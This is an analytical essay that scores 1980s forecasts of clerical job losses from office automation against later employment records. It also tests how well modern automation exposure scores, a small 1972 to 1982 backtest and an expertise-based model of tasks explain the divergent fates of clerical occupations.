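The table shows the scenario the team considered most likely. The workload rows show how many clerks, in thousands, the industry would have needed if productivity had stayed at its 1980 level.

| | 1980 | 1985 | 1990 | 1995 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
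| Banking: workload | 1,100 | 1,326 | 1,551 | 1,781 | 2,001 |
| Banking: labour saved | 0% | 7% | 19% | 37% | 59% |
| Banking: clerks needed | 1,100 | 1,228 | 1,261 | 1,121 | 824 |
| Insurance: workload | 924 | 1,024 | 1,124 | 1,225 | 1,324 |
| Insurance: labour saved | 0% | 7% | 18% | 36% | 57% |
| Insurance: clerks needed | 924 | 952 | 919 | 780 | 568 |

For banks, the volume of work, *V*, is 2,001/1,100, or 1.82, and *s* × *g* × *d* is 0.588. Multiplying 1 − 0.588, or 0.412, by 1.82 gives 0.75, a fall of 25%. The fall in insurance is 39%. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985) reports smaller falls from the same study, 10% in banking and 22% in insurance, perhaps because it used a different scenario.

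In both industries, the workload grows by about the same amount every five years while the labour saving accelerates, so a decline has to come eventually. The team expected two breakthroughs to cause the acceleration. Machines that could read print or recognise speech would be in widespread use by 1992, and artificial intelligence would produce "self-generating" software by 1998.

The team also expected automation to save almost the same share of time in every clerical job. It forecast that by 2000 the same work would take bank tellers and file and data entry clerks 39% of the time it had taken in 1980, and secretaries 46%. It reasoned that inventors would turn to whichever tasks remained expensive, so savings in jobs that were hard to automate at first would soon catch up.

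Hunt and Hunt found this implausible. Between 1970 and 1978, telephone operators' share of bank employment fell by 60%, while computer operators' share rose by 116%. They suspected that the six functions were so general that they made different jobs look alike.

### An 80% saving on typing

Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin of New York University made a forecast for the whole economy in *The Impacts of Automation on Employment, 1963-2000* (1984). Their typing assumptions show how much a forecast can depend on one number. They assumed that word processing would affect all of a typist's work (*s* = 1), save 80% of the time it took (*g* = 0.8) and reach 70% of typists by 1990 (*d* = 0.7). Under these assumptions, a fixed amount of work needs 56% fewer typists.

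They assumed that 24% of secretaries typed full time and the rest spent a fifth of their time typing, so typing took up 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.2, or about 39%, of all secretaries' time. The same labour saving and diffusion would then reduce the number of secretaries by 22% if the volume of work stayed the same.

The 80% came from a 1978 article in the trade magazine *Administrative Management*, which reported that word processing could raise output at least fivefold. Leontief and Duchin also cited studies with much lower savings, and Hunt and Hunt complained that they never explained why they chose the highest. The lower estimates give very different results:

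| Evidence | Labour saving *g* | Typists needed | Secretaries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade magazine | 80% | −56% | −22% |
| Wall Street law firm | up to 50% | −35% | −14% |
| Research organisation | 20% | −14% | −5% |

The Office of Technology Assessment describes the assumptions for secretaries differently, with word processing affecting 80% of a secretary's time in 2000. The two accounts may describe different years. The forecast used a single figure for secretaries, typists and stenographers together, which was 65% of the 1977 labour per unit of work in 1990 and 45% in 2000. Weighting the 1990 savings above by the number of typists and secretaries gives 68%, close to the forecast's 65%. The assumptions for 2000, which include further savings from other office technology, give about 43%, close to the forecast's 45%.

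Leontief and Duchin put these savings into an input-output model, which records what each industry buys from the others. If consumers buy more cars, for example, the model also raises the demand for steel and for clerks in both industries. They took the growth in demand from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and assumed that only computers would raise productivity. The projected number of farmers and farm workers rose by 46% between 1982 and 1995 because the model included more demand for food but almost no improvement in farming methods.

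With demand at the Bureau's level, the model needed more workers than the country would have. Leontief and Duchin therefore added a scenario that reduced demand until the jobs matched the available workforce. It gives these projections, in thousands:

| Occupation | 1982 | 1995 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries, including typists | 4,951 | 4,592 | −7% |
| Office machine operators | 811 | 224 | −72% |
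| Bank tellers | 494 | 404 | −18% |
| Telephone operators | 355 | 356 | 0% |
| Cashiers | 1,568 | 2,186 | +39% |
| Other clerical workers | 9,853 | 10,024 | +2% |
| All clerical workers | 18,032 | 17,786 | −1% |
| All workers | 107,284 | 143,753 | +34% |

### Forecasts that extended past trends

Matthew Drennan of Columbia University based the forecast in *Implications of Computer and Communications Technology for Less Skilled Service Employment Opportunities* (1983) on past trends, without estimating what machines could do to each task. The study covers six industries that employed many office workers, including banking, insurance and business services. Drennan assumed that from 1983 each industry would grow at its average rate for 1969–1979, and that each occupation's share of the staff would keep changing as it had between 1970 and 1978.

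The number of clerks in the six industries would then increase from 3.1 million in 1978 to 4.2 million in 1990, or by 34%, while total employment grew by 45%. In a second version of the forecast, productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster and the number of clerks increased by 25%. Hunt and Hunt objected that both versions assumed the same demand, although higher productivity should have lowered prices and brought in more business.

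The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected employment from 1982 to 1995 for the whole economy. It forecast the output and employment of each industry, then used staffing ratios to divide the jobs among occupations. Its analysts adjusted the ratios where they expected technology to change them, but did not publish their reasons. Hunt and Hunt worked backwards from the projections and found that changes in staffing ratios removed only 588,000 clerical jobs, or 3.1% of the 1982 total. The projected growth of industries and the economy added far more. The number of clerks was therefore projected to rise by 26.5%, from 18.7 million to 23.7 million, compared with 28.1% for total employment.

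The Bureau did consider the volume of work. For bookkeepers, it assumed that computers would continue to slow job growth but that a rapid increase in business would offset this, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Its low, middle and high projections for 1995 were 23.5, 24.0 and 24.5 million clerical workers, compared with 19.0 million in 1982 (Roessner 1985, *Market Penetration of Office Automation Equipment; Trends and Forecasts*). The range is narrow because the three projections assumed different rates of economic growth but the same amount of office automation.

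### What the reviewers expected

The Office of Technology Assessment thought the Bureau had underestimated the effect of computers by linking each occupation too closely to the growth of its industries. It expected the number of office jobs to level off between 1985 and 2000 and possibly begin to fall, but gave no figures. It counted managers and professionals as office workers.

Hunt and Hunt expected clerical jobs to grow about as fast as jobs overall, or slightly more slowly. They called a fall in the total number of clerical jobs "extremely unlikely" for the foreseeable future. They expected filing and other back-office work to grow much more slowly than average, and jobs that dealt with customers to grow at the average rate or faster. They thought the future of bank tellers was very uncertain, but wrote of secretaries that "the absolute number of these jobs will definitely increase."

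Hunt and Hunt were less definite about dates, because they thought even a ten-year forecast was at the limit of what the available methods could do. In their shorter report of February 1986, they found it extremely difficult to believe that clerical growth could be much below average over the next decade, which means until about 1996.

### Finding an outcome to compare

The forecasts started from different estimates of the number of clerks in 1982. Leontief and Duchin used 18.0 million, while the Bureau's projections used 18.7 million employees, or 19.0 million with the self-employed. The count from the household survey was 18.4 million. The one-million gap between the lowest and highest figures is about four times the fall that Leontief and Duchin predicted by 1995.

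The categories that the household survey adopted in 1983 also leave out cashiers, whom both projections had included. Without them, the Bureau's projected increase becomes 25%, and Leontief and Duchin's projected fall becomes 5%.

Clerks' share of employment gives a rough estimate of how their number changed between 1982 and 1995. NBER reports that the share fell from about 17% in 1980 to just under 12% in 2019. If it fell in a straight line, it was about 15.1% in 1995, a tenth lower than in 1982. If total employment grew at its average pace for 1980–2025, it rose by 17% between 1982 and 1995, and the number of clerks rose by about 5%. If total employment instead rose by the 28% that the Bureau projected, the number of clerks rose by about 15%.

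The actual increase was therefore probably between 5% and 15%. The Bureau's forecast was 10 to 20 percentage points too high, and Leontief and Duchin's was too low by the same amount. This estimate would be wrong if the share stayed near its peak until the mid-1990s and then dropped quickly.

Leontief and Duchin's clerical total would have been further off if they had predicted less growth in total employment. Excluding cashiers, clerks fall from 15.3% of workers to 10.9% in their forecast. If total employment had grown by 28% instead of 34%, the same fall in share would have cut the number of clerks by about 10%. Their model predicted extra jobs in farming and other work that computers hardly affected, which hid part of their error about computers.

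The best matching counts for individual occupations are mostly from 1980 and 2025. The figure for secretaries combines a 2024 count with a 2025 count of typists.

| Occupation | Bureau's projection, 1982–1995 | Leontief and Duchin, 1982–1995 | Actual change, 1980–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionists | +50% | – | +76% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | +34% | – | −27% |
| Bank tellers | +30% | −18% | −29% |
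| Secretaries, typists and stenographers | +24% | −7% | about −55% |
| File clerks | +9% | – | −76% |
| Telephone operators | +8% | 0% | −88% |
| Keypunch or data entry operators | −11% | – | −65% |

The last column runs 30 years past the year the forecasts were for, so it is a fair test only of how they ranked the occupations. The Bureau ranked them well, with a rank correlation of 0.89 on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). But it expected six of the seven occupations to grow, and six had shrunk by 2025. The correlation might be lower across all clerical work, because the table covers only seven occupations and most of the later figures come from lists of declining jobs.

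Leontief and Duchin ranked tellers, secretaries and telephone operators by change in employment in the reverse of the actual order. But they expected office machine operators to decline most, which was broadly right if that group included keypunch operators, as its size suggests.

There were still slightly more tellers in 2002 than in 1985, but the number of secretaries, typists and stenographers fell by about a fifth between 1980 and 2004. The Bureau counted 975,000 typists in 1982 and expected 1.13 million in 1995. In 2000 there were 282,000 full-time word processors and typists. Even if another 100,000 typists worked part time that year, the number had fallen by about 61% since 1982, which is more than the 56% that Leontief and Duchin's assumptions imply for 1990 at a constant volume of work.

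### The scores

| Forecast | Ranking | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia Tech, 1980–2000 | Poor: nearly equal savings in every job | About right for tellers, but only by 2025 | About 25 years early for tellers |
| Leontief and Duchin, 1982–1995 | Poor: three occupations in reverse order | Total 10 to 20 points too low | Fall in clerks' share about 30 years early |
| Drennan, 1978–1990 | None within clerical work | No matching count for the six industries | Right that clerks' share would soon fall |
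| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1982–1995 | Good | Total 10 to 20 points too high | Missed most of the early fall in clerks' share |
| Office of Technology Assessment, 1985–2000 | Good on data entry, otherwise too general to score | No figures | Too early if it meant a fall in the number of clerks |
| Hunt and Hunt, about 1986–1996 | Right on receptionists and file clerks, wrong on secretaries | Right that the total would not fall much, too high on growth | Expected no long decline in clerks' share |

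The Georgia Tech score for size depends on a match between two declines of 29% over different periods. Multiplying the team's forecast for all bank clerks by the tellers' share of them gives a fall from 411,000 tellers in 1980 to 290,000 in 2000. The national count of tellers fell by the same percentage between 1980 and 2025. The match is partly luck, because the later decline owed much to mobile banking, which the team did not forecast. In 2002, two years after the forecast period ended, there were more tellers than in 1985.

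National occupational counts are a good test of the forecast for bank clerks only in the case of tellers, because few tellers work outside banking. The counts provide no similar test of the insurance forecast, because most insurance clerks have the same job titles as clerks in other industries.

The team's prediction of equal savings fits the record badly. The team put receptionists and telephone operators in one group, but by 2025 the number of receptionists had risen by three-quarters and the number of telephone operators had fallen by almost nine-tenths. Both jobs consist largely of communication, so a broad list of functions would hardly distinguish between them.

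Leontief and Duchin expected clerks other than cashiers to fall from 15.3% of workers in 1982 to 10.9% by 1995. The office support share was about 11% in 2025, which suggests that the decline they predicted took about three times as long as they expected. The comparison is approximate because the office support share started higher.

### Were the objections right?

Hunt and Hunt had several objections to the two forecasts of large savings, and the record supports some of them better than others.

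Critics thought both forecasts overestimated how quickly offices would adopt the machines. Leontief and Duchin also applied the same adoption rate to every industry and size of firm, although banks and insurers already had much of the equipment and could not gain from it twice. But their overall rate for secretaries was close to what happened. They assumed that 70% would have word processors by 1990, and Dillender and Forsythe cite figures showing that 77% of secretaries used a computer at work in 1989. Some of those secretaries may have done little word processing, but slow adoption does not convincingly explain why the forecast failed.

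Hunt and Hunt's objection to the assumed labour savings has more support. They argued that equipment breaks down, training takes time and some savings never reduce the payroll. A firm with one secretary still needs a secretary when the typing takes half as long. The savings Leontief and Duchin assumed for 1990 would have cut the number of secretaries and typists by about 32% if the volume of work had stayed constant. By 2004, the actual number, including stenographers, had fallen by only about 21%. Either the machines saved less labour than Leontief and Duchin assumed or offices had more work, and we can't tell which from the employment figures.

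Market forecasts from the time also suggest that firms had reasons beyond cutting staff to buy the machines. Roessner cites an estimate by the research firm International Data Corporation that businesses would invest $195 billion in office automation between 1983 and 1987 and save only $110 billion in labour. The rest of the return had to come from faster service and better decisions. Roessner also found that training and implementation cost at least as much as the equipment, and warned that these costs and ordinary inertia could slow adoption. Hunt and Hunt thought the Georgia Tech forecast of a year earlier appeared to make no allowance for such problems.

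Hunt and Hunt's strongest objection was that none of the forecasts allowed for cheaper office work bringing in more business. Roessner's team and Drennan extrapolated from past growth, and Leontief and Duchin used the Bureau of Labor Statistics' demand forecast.

This leaves out changes such as the growth in the number of bank branches. If that number had stayed constant, the cut in tellers per branch between 1988 and 2004 would have removed a third of teller jobs. But the number of urban branches rose by 40%, so the implied loss is only about 6% (0.67 × 1.4 = 0.94). The expansion was partly due to deregulation.

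Leontief and Duchin also assumed that word processing would create extra work only temporarily, and that good management could prevent it. Hunt and Hunt called this assumption "untenable", because people would ask for more drafts, more form letters and more frequent reports once these cost less. Hunt and Hunt were probably right about the extra drafts, but nobody measured how much typing offices would have done without word processors.

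Porter (1987), in *A Two‐Factor Model of the Effects of Office Automation on Employment*, weighed the labour saving from office automation against the growth in workload that better information technology would cause. Even after allowing for this extra work, the experts in the forecast expected a modest decline in the amount of office labour needed.

### The tasks that left clerical work

Hunt and Hunt's main objections all implied more clerical jobs than the pessimists expected. Their own forecast was too optimistic because it included nothing that could reduce clerical employment by more than the labour saved.

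Managers who did their own typing took the whole task away from typists. The extra drafts that Hunt and Hunt expected did not give typists more work, because managers typed those too. This may be why the number of typists fell so far even though the estimated labour saving of 80% was probably too high.

The Office of Technology Assessment came closest to foreseeing that typing and data entry would move away from clerks. It noted that executives who would never have typed before were already drafting letters and reports on word processors. It also listed three ways offices could stop keying in data: computers could exchange it directly, customers could enter it themselves, and machines could capture it from paper or speech. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now gives similar reasons for the decline of data entry jobs.

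But the agency did not turn these observations into a forecast for typists or secretaries. It also expected automation to move some work in the opposite direction, from managers to lower-paid clerks.

Roessner combined sales forecasts with the Bureau's employment projections and concluded that nearly all clerical workers would have electronic keyboards by about 1990, and every manager and professional would have a workstation by about 1995. A forecaster could have used the second date to estimate when secretaries would start to lose typing work, but none of the four employment forecasts used it this way.

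Hunt and Hunt had a reasonable case for relying on the previous decade, because clerks' staffing ratios had risen between 1972 and 1982 and earlier warnings of mass unemployment had been wrong. They concluded that it would be "sheer folly" to shape policy around a possible decline in clerical jobs. The National Research Council panel also expected moderate change over the next ten years, but it was less sure. It recommended help for workers who had to change jobs, and proposed stronger measures in case the changes proved more severe than expected.

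## Would today's exposure scores have predicted the clerical record?

The forecasters of the 1980s estimated labour savings for a few groups of clerks at a time. Economists have since built exposure scores that apply a single rule to hundreds of occupations. Four of these scores dominate discussions of automation. Some have newer versions, but the originals show most clearly what such a score measures.

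### How the scores work

The oldest exposure score is based on the idea of a routine task. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) defines a task as routine if a machine can perform it by following explicit programmed rules, and as non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to program them. Its examples of routine mental work include record-keeping, calculation and the repetitive customer service of a bank teller.

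They measured each job's routine content with ratings from the government's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. A job was high in routine mental work if it required close adherence to set limits, tolerances or standards, and high in routine manual work if it required finger dexterity. Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, updated the measure. In the same year, David Autor and David Dorn combined the ratings into one figure, routine task intensity:

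RTI = ln *R* − ln *M* − ln *A*

*R*, *M* and *A* are an occupation's ratings for routine, manual and abstract tasks. Clerical jobs score high because they involve a lot of routine work and little manual or abstract work.

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published the best-known score in 2013. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model relating those labels to nine job characteristics, such as originality and negotiation, taken from O*NET, the database that replaced the *Dictionary*. They used the model to estimate a probability of computerisation for 702 occupations, and classed 47% of American employment as high risk, 19% as medium and 33% as low. Autor and Thompson (2026) reproduce this breakdown in *Expertise*.

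Frey and Osborne put most clerks in the high-risk group. They gave bank tellers a 0.98 probability of automation, file clerks 0.97 and receptionists 0.96. File clerks and receptionists thus had almost the same score, but between 1980 and 2025 the number of file clerks fell by 76% while the number of receptionists rose by 76%. Frey and Osborne also gave no firm date, suggesting only that automation might take a decade or two.

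Michael Webb's 2020 scores for software, robots and AI are based on patents. Webb extracted verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from patent titles and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. A task scores high for a technology if its pairs are common in that technology's patents, and an occupation's score combines those of its tasks. The software score is an awkward guide to office work because software patents also cover industrial controls and physical machinery. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) calls it a "mixed construct" for this reason. The inclusion of those patents may be why plant operators, rather than clerks, are at the top of Webb's list.

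Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors designed the fourth score for large language models in 2023. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, describe its rubric, which asks whether a model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. Each task goes into one of four classes:

- **E0:** no meaningful exposure.
- **E1:** the model alone could halve the time.
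- **E2:** the model could do so only with additional software.
- **E3:** the model would need to understand images.

The usual score gives an E1 task full credit and an E2 or E3 task a credit of *δ*, set at one half. Suppose an occupation has ten equally long tasks, with three in E1, four in E2 and three in E0. Its score is (3 + 4 × 0.5)/10, or 0.5. The score would be 0.3 if *δ* were 0 and 0.7 if *δ* were 1. Data can't determine which value is right, because *δ* is the credit given for software that may not exist yet. Mouchel and colleagues used seven AI models to build a newer index, which gave a lower count of exposed workers than the 2023 score did with *δ* at one half, but a higher count than it did with *δ* at 0.

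Eloundou and co-authors found high exposure in jobs that involve writing or routine information processing, as most clerical jobs do. In the forecasting formula, their score provides the exposure, *s*, and implies a labour saving, *g*, of at least one half on the exposed tasks, but it does not provide *d* or *V*.

### Their record as predictors

The strongest evidence for the routine measure concerns tasks rather than jobs. Autor and colleagues studied the American workforce from 1960 to 1998 and found that shifts away from routine tasks within industries were small and statistically insignificant in the 1960s. The shifts then accelerated in each later decade, mainly in industries that were computerising quickly. They estimated that changes in tasks explained 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from task changes within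 occupations that kept the same name, and employment counts do not show those changes.

Webb tested the software score against employment from 1980 to 2010. An increase in exposure from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with a 7% to 11% fall in an occupation's share of employment within its industry. This supports using the score to rank occupations across the whole economy, but the effect is small compared with the differences among clerical jobs, such as that between file clerks and receptionists.

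A longer test suggests that even the direction of the relationship between exposure and employment can change. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, compared patents with descriptions of occupations in each decade since 1850. Occupations with higher average exposure generally had slower employment growth afterwards. But exposure of mental tasks was associated with employment gains before the computer era, and with losses only after the 1960s. The earlier gains match the clerical record, in which the number of clerks multiplied while tabulators and bookkeeping machines spread.

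Liu and colleagues also found that among occupations with the same average exposure, those whose exposure was concentrated in a few tasks did better, because workers could spend more time on their other tasks. Automatic telephone switching, in contrast, replaced nearly everything a switchboard operator did. The four scores, as usually reported, can't distinguish these two cases because each is a single number per occupation.

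In a 2022 review for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Michael Handel took a simpler approach and counted the jobs in 27 occupations that prominent books and papers on automation had named as vulnerable. The total grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, compared with 6.6% for all jobs. The Bureau had projected 7.8%. The table gives the results for five office and retail occupations on the list.

| Occupation | Change, 1999–2009 | Projected change, 2008–2018 | Actual change, 2008–2018 |
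|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −37% | −11% | −51% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | −36% | +8% | −21% |
| Cashiers | +9% | +4% | +3% |
| Stockers and order fillers | +4% | +7% | +11% |
| Customer service representatives | +23% | +18% | +32% |

The number of telemarketers halved while the number of customer service representatives grew by a third, even though both groups spend much of the day on the telephone. Customer service gained about 720,000 jobs, more than three times as many as telemarketers and ticket agents lost together. The large declines had begun before 2008, so Handel saw little sign that newer technology had changed the earlier trend.

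Between 1999 and 2018, only 15% of occupations, which held 9% of jobs in 1999, shrank by a quarter or more per decade. Handel chose that threshold for comparison with Frey and Osborne's 47%, since a fall of 25% per decade comes to 44% over twenty years. But Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs were in occupations that could be automated, not how many would disappear, so Handel's comparison is a better test of how people used the score than of the score itself. Autor and Thompson complain that economists habitually equate exposure with job loss.

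The review is also weak evidence about clerks. Handel tested only the examples that writers on automation had chosen. They include no typists, file clerks, secretaries, telephone operators or bank tellers, so the review leaves out most of the clerical occupations that shrank furthest. He also thought that earlier computer technology had probably affected 17 of the 27 occupations, so AI and robots alone cannot explain how those jobs grew or shrank.

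The scores also disagree. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) compares a new score with the older ones. Its overall index was higher for jobs with more routine mental work (a coefficient of 0.05 per standard deviation) but lower for jobs with a high Frey and Osborne probability (−0.16). *The atomic structure of work* (2026) compares Frey and Osborne's probabilities with later AI scores and reports that the most and least exposed kinds of work changed places within about a decade. Some disagreement is reasonable, because the scores describe different technologies, but a forecast for clerks may depend on which score the forecaster chooses.

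### A small backtest, 1972 to 1982

The following example illustrates how a routine score might have performed on clerical jobs. It covers eight occupations, too few for a proper test. The employment figures, in thousands, are from Hunt and Hunt.

All but three of the marks for routine content follow descriptions of the work from before or during the period. In 1958 Paschell and Willis considered filing and the operation of bookkeeping and billing machines especially easy to automate, and thought secretaries, receptionists and insurance claim clerks were safe. The marks for telephone operators, payroll clerks and tellers are new judgements. All three are high because operators connected the number a caller asked for, payroll clerks repeated the same calculations every pay period, and tellers received, paid out and recorded money under fixed rules.

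| Occupation | Routine content | 1972 | 1981 | 1982 | Change, 1972–1982 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and billing machine operators | High | 69 | 49 | 42 | −39% |
| Telephone operators | High | 394 | 308 | 283 | −28% |
| File clerks | High | 274 | 315 | 278 | +1% |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | High | 185 | 231 | 224 | +21% |
| Secretaries | Low | 2,964 | 3,917 | 3,847 | +30% |
| Receptionists | Low | 439 | 675 | 672 | +53% |
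| Insurance adjusters, examiners and investigators | Low | 109 | 191 | 200 | +83% |
| Bank tellers | High | 290 | 569 | 561 | +93% |
| All clerical workers | – | 14,329 | 18,564 | 18,466 | +29% |

Pairing each of the five high-routine occupations with each of the three low-routine ones gives 15 comparisons. The low-routine occupation grew faster in 12 of them, or 80%, whereas guessing would get about half right. The other three comparisons all involve tellers. Ending the period in 1981, before most of the recession's effect, changes the occupations' growth percentages but not their order.

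This success depends on a few debatable decisions, such as how to mark tellers. Paschell and Willis thought contact with the public protected a job, which supports marking tellers' exposure as low. That would make all 16 of the resulting comparisons correct. Yet Autor and colleagues later used bank tellers as an example of routine work, which suggests a high mark. The low mark fits the years to 1982 and the high mark fits the decline after 2002, so choosing between them requires deciding which period to predict.

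Stenographers are a harder case. Turning speech into written text was not routine by the 2003 definition, because no program could do it. Even in 2003, Autor and colleagues noted that speech recognition software could process only rudimentary conversation. Paschell and Willis also thought stenographers were safe. But the number of stenographers fell 47%, from 125,000 to 66,000, a larger drop than for any occupation in the table. Adding them as a ninth occupation with low routine content reduces the score to 12 correct comparisons out of 20. Dictating machines could not transcribe speech, but they recorded it for a typist to transcribe later, so a stenographer no longer had to be in the room.

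The same marks do moderately well in other periods. Checked against census counts for the eight occupations in the 1960s, they are correct in 10 of 15 comparisons. For 1980 to 2025, comparable figures exist for six of the occupations, treating secretaries, typists and stenographers as one group, and the marks are correct in 6 of 8 comparisons. Routine content is therefore of some use in ranking occupations, at least for this small selection.

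To predict the size of the changes, the forecaster needs values for the rest of the formula. Suppose exposure, *s*, is 0.6 for the high-routine jobs and 0.2 for the low-routine ones, and *g* and *d* are both 0.5. If the volume of work grows by 21.1%, in line with total employment, the high-routine jobs should grow by 3% (0.85 × 1.211 = 1.03) and the low-routine jobs by 15% (0.95 × 1.211 = 1.15).

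These predictions miss the actual changes by an average of 38 percentage points, as would a forecast that ignored tasks and assumed every occupation would grow by 21.1%. The task marks improve the predictions for machine and telephone operators but worsen them for tellers, secretaries and insurance adjusters. Other invented values would give somewhat different errors, but no pair of values for *s* could have produced both a 39% fall in one high-routine job and a 93% rise in another.

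The exposure scores do not predict when jobs will be lost. File clerks have the same high score throughout, although their recorded number rose by 151% in the 1960s, barely changed between 1972 and 1982, and then fell by three-quarters.

For word processors, a typist's score under the Eloundou rubric would have depended on which study the forecaster believed. The trade magazine's 80% saving would have made typing fully exposed, the research organisation's 20% would have made it unexposed, and the law firm's "up to 50%" was on the threshold. Someone who typed all day would have scored either 1 or 0, and neither score would have accounted for managers doing their own typing.

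### The problem of hindsight

Autor and colleagues defined routine tasks in 2003, after computers had spent three decades taking over much of the work their paper gives as examples. A definition written after those changes is likely to fit them. If the researchers chose it partly because it explained the decline of filing and bookkeeping, that decline is not independent evidence that the definition has predictive value.

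The objection is serious but not decisive, because the basic idea is older. Autor and colleagues credit many of their ideas to a 1960 essay by Herbert Simon, and Paschell and Willis made a similar distinction in 1958. A forecaster in 1972 could have used the category but would have had difficulty deciding which tasks belonged in it, as the cases of tellers and stenographers show.

The classification's boundary also moves. In 2003, Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque as examples of tasks that nobody could reduce to programmed rules. Handel notes that self-driving vehicles began to change opinions about what computers could do in 2005. Autor and colleagues had described their limits as those of existing technology, and they knew that researchers were developing pattern-recognition software. But anyone who used their classification for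 a twenty-year forecast would have treated a temporary limit as permanent.

Task descriptions can also introduce hindsight. The *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* left many entries unchanged for years, and O*NET describes jobs as they became after computers arrived. A researcher who applies modern descriptions to the secretaries of 1972 will underestimate their exposure to the word processor, because those descriptions include much less typing than secretaries did then. Scores based on today's occupations also omit those that have disappeared, such as tabulating machine operator, one of the clearest cases of decline in the record.

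Liu and colleagues tried to solve this by having a large language model with web search write task descriptions for each decade from 1850 to 2010. This is better than using one modern description throughout, but the model had access to text written long after each decade ended. Its description of a file clerk's work in 1960 may overemphasize tasks that later writers discussed because computers had taken them over.

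Asking a model to rate past exposure directly has the same weakness. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge which tasks robots, machines and computers could automate, and the ratings correlated strongly with routine task intensity. This could be because both measures capture something real about the work, or because GPT-4o learned from the many papers that describe routine jobs as automatable.

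A fair backtest would use only what a forecaster could have known at the start. For a test beginning in 1972, the task descriptions would have to date from 1972 or earlier, and the evidence about technology from machines already on sale, published research and patents. The people rating the tasks should not know what happened to the jobs, which is difficult because it is well known that typists declined. Hiding job titles and dates from human raters might help. Using a language model trained only on text from before 1972 to rate the tasks would be a stronger safeguard, if enough text survives to train a capable one.

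The test would also need to include every occupation that existed at the start, even those that later vanished, and to use the same definitions throughout. A change in classification could make a correct prediction look wrong. For example, the number of keypunch operators fell by 13% between 1972 and 1981, but the reclassification of word processor operators put the 1982 count 28% above the 1972 level.

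Finally, researchers would have to set the end date, the expected diffusion and the expected volume of work before looking at the results. Otherwise they could count the same score as a failure in 1982, because teller jobs had grown, and as a success in 2025, because they had declined. They would also need a simpler forecast for comparison, such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 1982 method, which ranked clerical occupations well without scoring their tasks. Task scores help to forecast how occupations will rank only if they improve on methods like that one.

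## Why the remaining tasks matter: accounting clerks and inventory clerks

In 1980 a task-based forecaster would have had trouble telling accounting clerks and inventory clerks apart. Accounting clerks recorded transactions, reconciled bank statements and compiled tables. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications, compiled inventories and worked out prices. Both jobs included many routine tasks, and computers took over a large part of them. Autor and Thompson compare what happened next:

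| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Their real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

The forecasting formula can reproduce both employment figures only by assuming very different volumes of work. If computers saved 30% of the labour in each job, *V* must have been about 1.0 for accounting clerks and 3.9 for inventory clerks. The pay figures are harder to explain this way. If employers had simply needed fewer accounting clerks, there should have been downward pressure on their pay. If a boom in warehousing had created the inventory jobs, inventory clerks' pay should have risen.

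Both comparisons depend on matching the occupation codes of 1980 with those of 2018, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

### Expertise and bundled tasks

Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, base their explanation on the tasks that computers did not take over. Accounting software automated filing and basic arithmetic, leaving accounting clerks with complex reconciliations and other problem-solving. Inventory systems and handheld scanners automated tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left inventory clerks mainly with counting and stocking.

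Their formal model has four main assumptions:

1. Tasks form a single ranking by the expertise they need. A worker can do any task at or below their own level and none above it.
2. Every job also contains generic tasks, which anyone can do but machines cannot.
3. Each worker must do all the tasks in the job's bundle that machines have not taken over, so the hardest remaining task determines who can enter the occupation.
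4. Among the tasks that need expertise, machines take over the easiest first and work upwards.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that expertise is spread evenly across the workforce from 0 to 100, and a new machine can do any non-generic task that requires expertise of 40 or less.

| | Accounting clerk | Inventory clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, with the expertise each needs | Opening post (0), posting entries (20), tracing errors (70) | Counting (0), shelving (0), pricing (40) |
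| Task the machine takes over | Posting entries | Pricing |
| Workers who could do the job before | 30% | 60% |
| Workers who can do it afterwards | 30% | 100% |
| Average expertise of the tasks before | 30 | 13 |
| Average expertise afterwards | 35 | 0 |

Both jobs would get the same exposure score, since each loses one task in three. But the accounting clerk used to spend a third of the day tracing errors and can now spend half the day doing so. Each clerk produces more, and pay rises. In inventory work, pricing was the only task that kept 40% of workers out of the job. Once the machine does the pricing, those workers can apply too, and the extra competition lowers pay.

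Individual clerks can do better or worse than their occupation as a whole. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) model workers who have a different level of skill in each task. A machine that took over posting would hurt an accounting clerk who was quick at posting but poor at tracing errors, and help a colleague with the opposite strengths.

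In Autor and Thompson's equations, expertise runs from 0 to 1. Write *h* for the hardest task in a job and *I* for the hardest task a machine can do. The job contains an amount *h* of expert work and θ(1 − *h*) of generic work, where θ is a constant. While *I* is below *h*, machines do this share of it:

*I* / (*h* + θ(1 − *h*))

If θ is 1.5, as in the paper's illustrations, and *h* is 0.6, machines do 25% of the job when *I* is 0.3 and 50% when *I* is 0.6. Pay in the job rises until *I* reaches 0.6, provided the machines are productive enough. Pay then drops suddenly to what anyone can earn, and the number of workers jumps. As machines improve further, employment in the job gradually declines.

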